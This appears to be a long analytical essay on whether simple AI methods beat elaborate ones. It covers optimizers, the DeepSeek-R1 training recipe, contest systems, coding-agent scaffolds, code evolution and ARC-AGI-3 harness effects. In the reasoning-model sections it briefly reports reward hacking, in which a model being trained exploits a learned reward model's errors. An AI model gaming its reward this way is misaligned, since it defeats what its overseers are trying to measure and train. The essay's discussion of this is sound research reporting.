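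Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and also found that some newer optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW. But their ranking differed from that of Wen and colleagues, with AdEMAMix and MARS at the top for their 720-million-parameter models. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the number of tokens processed in each step, and partly to tuning. Equal tuning therefore shrank the newer methods' advantage but didn't remove it or settle which of them is best.

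Which method wins also depends on what the comparison holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons that used the same amount of data. AdamW did better on the language models when they were compared by measured training time, because the Muon calculation took up more than half of the running time. Wen and colleagues cite work showing that a good implementation can keep the extra time per step below 10%. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the researcher could try only one randomly chosen group of settings. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) report that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point with less data per parameter.

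Several AI companies have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it in the pretraining of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and Kimi K2 used a variant. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that it makes training about twice as efficient for models with several billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the trend fitted by Wen and colleagues, which predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Companies that pay for the compute have good reason to check that Muon helps, so their choice is evidence against extending the trend that far. It doesn't show that the gain is twofold, though, because even a speedup of 1.1 would save about 9% of the training data needed, which is worthwhile when pretraining is most of the cost.

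### Matching a score and reaching a new ability

A baseline that matches a published result comes after someone has decided what to predict and from what, collected and cleaned the data, chosen a measure of success, and shown that the problem can be solved. A forecaster usually wants to know about abilities that no system has yet, and nobody has done this work for those. The 12 matches out of 36 show that the complicated method was often unnecessary for the score, but not that a simple method would have reached that score first or could do something the complicated one can't.

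The choice of tasks matters too. All 36 come from studies that made their data public, and each has an answer key that a program can check predictions against. The selection rules also kept the data for each task below about 10 gigabytes, which probably favoured the baselines, because deep learning often gains most from very large datasets. Ellington and colleagues state that their sample doesn't represent the literature as a whole.

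Published re-tests are selected differently. Researchers are more likely to re-run a comparison that looks suspicious, and showing that a simple method beats a famous network makes a better paper than confirming that the network works as described. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated their ten re-runs on highly cited papers about relatively simple versions of the equations, so their 7 out of 10 shouldn't be applied to all 76.

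### Two frequencies that people confuse

How often simple methods work can be very different from the share of successes that come from simple methods. Suppose researchers try one simple method on each of 100 problems and solve 20. On each of the remaining 80, they make up to five attempts with elaborate methods, each with an independent 15% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.85^5, or about 44%, so the elaborate methods solve about 56% of the 80, or roughly 44 problems. Simple methods then account for 20 of 64 successes, or 31%, although they worked on only 20% of the problems.

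A historian who saw only the 64 solved problems would find that elaborate methods were responsible for more than two-thirds of them, and might conclude that an elaborate method is the better bet. But a single elaborate try had a lower chance of success (15%) than a single simple one (20%). Elaborate methods solved more problems because people made so many more attempts with them. If the chance per try stays the same and only the number of elaborate tries changes, the simple share changes a great deal:

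| Elaborate tries on each remaining problem | Problems they solve | Simple share of all successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 63% |
| 5 | 44 | 31% |
| 20 | 77 | 21% |

The share also falls if researchers try the simple method less often. Suppose they try it on only 50 of the 100 problems, perhaps because a plain method is hard to publish, and it solves 10. Five elaborate attempts on each of the other 90 problems then solve about 50. The simple method's share of the solved problems drops to 17%, even though the method is exactly as good as before.

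Published results also give a distorted picture because failures tend to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim examined 232 abstracts on solving these equations with machine learning that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 reported only positive results and none reported only negative results. They also compared 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage with 60 papers on a type of network known in the field to be slower than standard solvers. Relative speed was mentioned in 80% of the first group's abstracts and 8% of the second group's. Success rates estimated from published attempts are therefore likely to be too high, for simple and elaborate methods alike.

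A forecaster who wants to know whether a lab's crude method will work on a new problem needs the success rate of such attempts, which is 20% in the example. The 31% figure applies when the question is whether the solution will be simple, given that somebody finds one.

The 12 out of 36 from Ellington and colleagues instead estimates how often a simple method matches a complicated one that has already succeeded and been published in a leading journal. The sample excludes problems on which every method failed, which probably makes the figure too high as a guide to untested problems. It also excludes most problems that a simple method had already solved, because few people would build a new deep learning method for them, and that pushes the figure down. The study has no data on how large either group is.

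## Did a simple training recipe beat elaborate ones for reasoning models?

Re-tests of published results reveal little about which method will produce a new ability first. Reasoning models are a better test, because several researchers wrote down which methods they expected to matter before anyone had published a working recipe. A reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write a long, useful chain of thought before it answers. Many people expected that a good one would need a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and a search through alternative steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe that used neither.

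### Step rewards and tree search

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. In *The Q\* hypothesis*, Lambert (2023) guessed that OpenAI was generating trees of possible reasoning steps, scoring every step and training on the scores. Training usually gave one score to a whole response, which he found disappointing because a single score can't show which part of the response led to it.

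The step scores would come from a process reward model. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and trained a model to predict the labels. They scored a solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Three steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 give a score of 0.56, so one doubtful step can sharply lower a solution's score.

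Lightman and colleagues used questions from recent exams to test a reward model trained on scores for each step. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and the one the reward model picked was right 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct picked a right solution 63.8% of the time, and choosing the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. But they tested only the choice between finished solutions. They deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they hadn't shown that step scores were good for training it. They also cited earlier work in which feedback on steps and feedback on final answers did about equally well on grade-school problems.

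Tree search had its great successes in board games. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, describe how the best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, would work for language. The program starts from a partial solution, samples about five possible next steps, picks one, has the model finish the solution from there, and checks the answer. It then adds a visit to every step on that path, and a win if the answer was right. To decide where to look next, it chooses the step with the highest value of

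*w*/*N* + *α*√(ln *P* / *N*)

Here *w* is the step's wins, *N* is its visits, *P* is the number of visits to the step before it, and *α* sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried. With *α* = 1 and *P* = 12, a step with 6 wins in 10 visits scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. A step with 1 win in 2 visits scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search tries that one next despite its lower win rate.

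OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reported that analyses of such models pointed to a mixture of tree search, reinforcement learning and step-level feedback. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) gave a structural argument for adding tree search and step-level feedback. A model that trains on every solution with the right final answer also trains on solutions that reached it by bad reasoning.

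Rush and Ritter were more careful. They put plain guess-and-check first on their list of four candidates for o1's method. This means sampling many chains of thought, checking the answers, and training on the good ones. They noted that the method was extremely simple and scalable, but saw no evidence that a model trained this way would learn to plan or correct itself.

### The group update

DeepSeek's recipe is close to guess-and-check. It appears in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and in the *Nature* version of the same paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). To make the model called R1-Zero, the team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only been pretrained, and trained it on questions whose answers a program can check. A mathematics answer had to match the reference answer, and code had to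 pass its tests.

For each question the model writes 16 answers. Each answer gets a reward *r*, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts the reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout, but if all 16 answers have it, that adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training changes the network's weights to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

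The method uses two mechanisms to keep one update from changing the model too much. Let *ρ* be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. First, the method maximises the smaller of *ρA* and the same product with *ρ* held between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *ε* = 0.2, a right answer that has become 10% more probable contributes 1.1 × 1.73 ≈ 1.91. At 20% it contributes 2.08, and any further increase adds nothing. Second, the method applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

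The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a right answer contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Step rewards were meant to fix this. DeepSeek relied on volume instead. It trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, enough for much of the noise to average out.

The formula also implies that the recipe fails when all 16 answers to a question are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens about 7% of the time if each answer has a 15.6% chance of being right, and 98% of the time if the chance is one in a thousand. So the base model has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can make it reliable.

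GRPO is itself a simplification of an older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. In DeepSeek's comparison on one set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a commonly used default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning, the same pattern as in the optimizer studies. GRPO's advantage was mostly that it needed less memory and tuning.

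### The result, and two failed attempts

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The preprint originally gave the score after training as 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure. The revised preprint agrees with the journal version.

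R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without having been trained on examples chosen to demonstrate these behaviors. Rush and Ritter had doubted whether such a simple method could produce self-correction, and in R1-Zero it did.

DeepSeek had tried the elaborate methods too. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three problems with step rewards:

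- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Models did this unreliably, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes ("reward hacking"), and retraining the reward model costs more compute and complicates everything else.

The team still found step rewards good for ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had used them for.

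Tree search was difficult because text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to judge partial solutions, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one good enough for the model to keep improving.

The failures are weaker evidence than the success. DeepSeek describes them in a few paragraphs without scores, and says they don't show that the methods can't produce a good reasoning model. A lab also has little reason to keep fixing failed methods once it has found one that works.

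### Hand-designed strategies in programming contests

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students, it trained o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed strategy. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and several penalties, which OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

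The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning and no strategy specific to the contest. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, separate the contributions more finely:

| System | Codeforces rating |
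|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra programming training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full hand-designed strategy | 2214 |
| o3, no hand-designed strategy | 2724 |

The hand-designed strategy added 407 points. Discarding programs that failed the tests printed in the problem, a single obvious step, added 285 of them. The grouping, ranking and penalties added the other 122.

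OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning made the hand-built parts unnecessary. This is fair for o3 on these problems, but the comparison changes several things at once. o3 had more training compute and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't report how it would have done with the o1-ioi strategy added. OpenAI also still used a selection rule, though a very simple one. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. o3 also carried out some of the strategy itself. For hard-to-check problems, it often wrote a slow but reliable program and compared its output with that of the fast one.

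The engineered system, o1-ioi, was also the one that competed in 2024. When OpenAI let it submit all 10,000 programs per problem, with no selection, it scored 362.14. Its samples contained enough correct answers for a gold medal, but its selection strategy didn't pick enough of them within 50 submissions.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad asks for proofs, so matching a final answer isn't enough. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every line. According to the company's description, quoted by Rush and Ritter, the system searched over possible proof steps and trained on each proof that passed the check. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some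 solutions took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score of 35 points from models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. As with translation, the engineered system, here a formal one, reached a respectable level first, and the general approach soon passed it. The general approach was ahead on score, speed and convenience, though on a different set of problems.

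We can't tell as easily whether the 2025 systems were simple, because neither company explained its training in detail at the time, though Google said it had given its model a curated collection of solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems. DeepSeek had left proofs out of its training data because they are hard to check. The other two companies must have found a way to judge proofs written in ordinary language, and that method could be quite elaborate.

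### What the recipe leaves out

The update rule fits on a few lines, but it was applied to a base model with 671 billion parameters, already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words). *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. So the base model may well have been trained on worked reasoning like that R1-Zero later produced.

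To test this, DeepSeek ran the recipe on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1, when there was no output from reasoning models to copy. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the model's ordinary fine-tuned version, so copying can't explain the whole effect. But 22.3% is far below 77.9%, and two other small models that the team had tried earlier, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME, though their answers grew longer and more repetitive.

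On a medium-sized model with 32 billion parameters, the recipe reached 47.0%. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same model on answers from its best large model, with no reinforcement learning, it reached 72.6%. Anyone without a very large base model would have done better to fine-tune a smaller one on a stronger model's answers than to use the recipe.

Later base models can do much more before any such training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that three of them solve between 90.0% and 96.7% of the 2026 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. It leaves out a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, because its scores stayed close to zero in every setting tried. For the other three, a large part of what reinforcement learning has to do is make them reliably solve problems they can already solve sometimes.

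In a 2025 study known as "spurious rewards", Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. The training had apparently strengthened a useful habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had from pretraining, so an improvement on that model alone is poor evidence that a recipe teaches reasoning. The finding doesn't carry over directly to R1-Zero, which used a different base model and gained 62 points, but it is a good reason to repeat any such experiment on several base models.

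The training set had about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. These took work too, since people had written most of them for exams and contests. The questions are human knowledge in Rogers's sense, but like Brooks's image labels, they don't specify how the model should solve a problem.

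### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought and was weak outside tasks with checkable answers. R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, went through more training stages. The team fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning that people had helped rewrite, then ran reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping to one language. The remaining stages were fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

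| Test | R1-Zero | After the first fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

These figures from Guo and colleagues support both sides, because the simple recipe was enough for the mathematics score but DeepSeek needed the longer one for a product. The extra stages raised the AIME score by less than two points, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the other mathematics contest and the science questions. The first fine-tuning, which introduced human preferences about how reasoning should look, lowered the AIME score by 19 points before later training recovered the loss. But R1 was far better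 at following instructions and at conversation, and its programming rating was 585 points higher.

No program can check whether a reply is helpful, so for the last stage the team trained a model to rate helpfulness. They used its scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

### Adding tricks and removing them

Other groups soon modified the recipe. DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used. The plain group update reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. With several additions, it reached 50%, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, in half the training steps. The addition that helped most was skipping questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, since those questions have an advantage of zero.

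JustRL, from late 2025, trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters in a single stage with fixed settings, and matched or beat more complicated recipes with about half the compute. Adding two common tricks, a penalty for long answers and a more forgiving answer checker, made the results worse. However, both starting models had already learned to reason from the outputs of larger ones, so JustRL shows that the last stage of training can be simple but provides little evidence about the earlier stages.

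The two results are compatible. The plain method performed well below what was possible on one base model, and some of the tricks people had added since then weren't worth using on others.

### Does the training keep scaling?

A crude approach is supposed to improve with more compute, and Amodei told Patel that it does. He said that results on mathematics contests are "log-linear" in the length of training. This means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern in a wide variety of other tasks.

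The philosopher Toby Ord looked at similar curves in October 2025 and concluded that this kind of training scales poorly. On OpenAI's published chart for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model write for longer was much more effective, since 100 times more computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that the same rise through training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

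The disagreement here is smaller than it appears, because on a log-linear curve each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. What matters is who can afford it. Ord's best point is that scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total compute only while it is a small share of that total. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the compute used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, and that the early gains had needed little extra compute only because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing.

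He also argued that most of the benefit comes from longer chains of thought, which add to the cost of every use of the model. DeepSeek's data fit this. On a collection of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. But extra text isn't enough without the training. Generating 64 answers with GPT-4o and taking the most common one raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

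Ord's estimates rest on weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges. He read the slopes from one company's charts, which had no numbers on the compute axis, and an exam score that can't exceed 100% is a poor measure of ability near the top. His calculation also assumes the recipe stays the same, whereas DAPO got a slightly better result with half the steps. Amodei's claim is also hard to check. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, has no publicly known scaling law. Rising scores can't confirm the claim either, because companies change pretraining, data and answer length at the same time.

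### Step-by-step checks in 2026

Researchers still use step-level feedback, but some now try to combine it with a check that the model can't fool. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision to the group update and makes it depend on a verifier. The paper repeats DeepSeek's warning that a model trained directly on a learned judge's step scores will exploit the judge's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that tests whether each step has the declared form. It also cites recent work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

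These methods address DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking, one of three, and need fewer human labels. They do this by using only steps that a program can check, so defining a step in open-ended reasoning is as hard as before.

Engineering for particular contests has continued. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline with curated problems, synthetic data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers. Its developers used the 2025 informatics olympiad to choose further adaptations for the 2026 one. OpenAI had shown that a strong enough general model could do without such parts, but a team with a weaker model, or one that wants a few more points, may still have reason to use them.

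Formal proof is most useful when there is no reference answer to match, as with a new theorem in research mathematics, where few people may be able to referee a long argument. Lean checks every line of a proof, and a model can't change the result by writing more persuasively. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is the same translation work people did for AlphaProof in 2024.

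## Do AI agents need elaborate software around the model?

The hand-designed contest strategy that OpenAI built around o1 was a scaffold, and a stronger model soon did better without it. Scaffolds matter most for agents, models that carry out tasks by taking many actions, such as running commands and editing files. A model on its own only produces text, so an agent needs some software around it, but people disagree about how much.

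### One bug, two scaffolds

Suppose a calendar program crashes when a user adds one month to 31 January. A minimal scaffold, which is just a loop, sends the model the bug report and tells it to reply with a computer command. The model replies with a search for the function that adds months. The scaffold runs the search, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then prints the function, writes a short script that reproduces the crash, changes the code to return the last day of February, and runs the tests. One test fails because of leap years, so the model fixes that too and gives a command that ends the loop. The model chose each of these steps, and the scaffold only carried them out. Researchers call this pattern of acting, reading the result and acting again "ReAct".

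An elaborate scaffold divides the work. A retrieval program first picks code that resembles the bug report. A planner lists the steps, an actor carries them out with special tools for searching and editing, and a rater reviews the result and can send it back. The planner, actor and rater are usually the same model with different instructions.

These extra parts help if the model would otherwise fail to account for leap years, or stop before changing anything. They can also do harm. If the retrieval program misses the file that stores the lengths of the months, every later part works without that file, whereas a model in a bare loop could search again. The main weakness of the bare loop is that the conversation grows with every command, while the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window.

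### Coding agents

*Agentless* (2024) tested a simpler alternative to elaborate agents on 300 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, the system followed the same steps of trying to locate the fault, writing repairs and checking them, so the model never chose what to do next. It fixed 96 of the 300 (32%) at about $0.70 each, the best result of any open-source system at the time. But its designers had still built in a procedure for fixing bugs, partly because they doubted that the models of 2024 could manage without one.

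In a bare loop, the model decides what steps to take. The best-known example is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Its project page, *mini-swe-agent*, says it has 100 lines of Python, plus about 100 more of supporting code. The page also reports that, using this program, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by people. An archived table from Vals AI shows many later models scoring about 78% to 82% with the same program.

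These scores are now outdated, because OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding flawed tests. The flaws matter less when researchers compare two scaffolds with the same model, since both are scored on the same tests.

Companies have put a lot of work into their commercial coding agents, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found no clear advantage for one of them over a bare ReAct loop. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in the loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, and compared the "time horizon" of each, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. To see how much the result depended on the choice of tasks, METR redrew the tasks at random many times and recalculated. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of these samples.

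METR also compared OpenAI's Codex with METR's own Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5. Codex won in only 14.5% of samples, which isn't a statistically significant difference either. Triframe is the more elaborate of the two, so this result isn't a second win for simplicity, though people sometimes cite it as one. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with longer instructions. Both commercial products are also designed for a person who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

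Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, an identical rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

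Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. The extra material made almost no difference on 445 easier tasks, where the two scaffolds' success rates, averaged over four models, differed by 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

There were exceptions in both directions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but they were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found that each of three scaffolds tended to fail in its own way on both models tested, for example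 by idling until time ran out.

Very large published gaps need checking for faults like these. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Cost varied more than success across scaffolds. With one model, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. The lightest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, was not always the cheapest. With another model, it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used more tokens in total.

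All of these tasks are single jobs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used chains of requests on the same code, so that later work depends on earlier work. It tested four models, each in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller scaffolds. The fuller scaffold did clearly worse than mini-SWE-agent in five of the 12 comparisons and clearly better in none. This evidence for the bare loop is weaker than 12 independent comparisons would be, because all three comparisons for each model used the same single mini-SWE-agent run. One lucky run could have made all three fuller scaffolds look bad for that model.

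### Searching for programs

Some scaffolds use a model to search for a good program instead of fixing an existing one. In "code evolution", the software keeps a collection of candidate programs, picks promising ones, asks a model to change or combine them, scores the results and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical results. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared a similar open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods:

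- Independent sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour the better programs when it makes the selection.

Each method could spend $20 on model use for each of nine mathematical problems. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of them, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve beat sequential sampling on the other three. When packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, it reached 2.63598 against 2.63590. On an inequality about functions, where higher is better, it scored 0.8955 against 0.8795. On a problem of Erdős's, the gap was 0.0001.

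AlphaEvolve's published results show a bigger advantage on some problems. One problem is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods stopped at 438. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably far larger, and its developers supplied more expert knowledge, so we can't tell how much the search method contributed. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings hold at larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple method rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so its narrow wins and losses could easily change if the runs were repeated.

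How researchers set up the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one inequality, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for circle packing contain expert hints. It found its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. If only one method in a comparison gets such hints, the gains from them will be wrongly attributed to its search.

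The results were similar elsewhere, with some variation:

| Task | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten machine learning contests | 24 hours each | Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on 6; independent sampling beat it on 2 |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs each | Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
| Designing a scaffold for contest mathematics | 50 scaffolds for independent sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve | All the automatic designs initially did worse than a majority vote |

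Independent sampling did badly in the machine learning contests, which shows that some iteration can help. The last row is the biggest challenge to the case for elaborate scaffolds, because a majority vote just takes the most common of five or ten answers. The automatic methods tested each scaffold on so few questions that they tended to pick scaffolds that had scored well by luck. After Gideoni and colleagues retested the leading candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

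### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that scaffolds matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test in two scaffolds. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

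| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second scaffold than with maximum effort in the first, and for less money.

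The difference is what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and replaces long conversations with a summary, which is called "compaction". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this memory problem in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger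 effect in its own runs with Astra.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing models, because in that test every company's model gets the same minimal interface. Differences in score then come from the models rather than from the features each company provides. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing the harness added another 37.

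However, a shared interface isn't entirely neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness tests Astra in conditions it wasn't trained for. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the higher figure is more useful for predicting what a customer could do with Astra.

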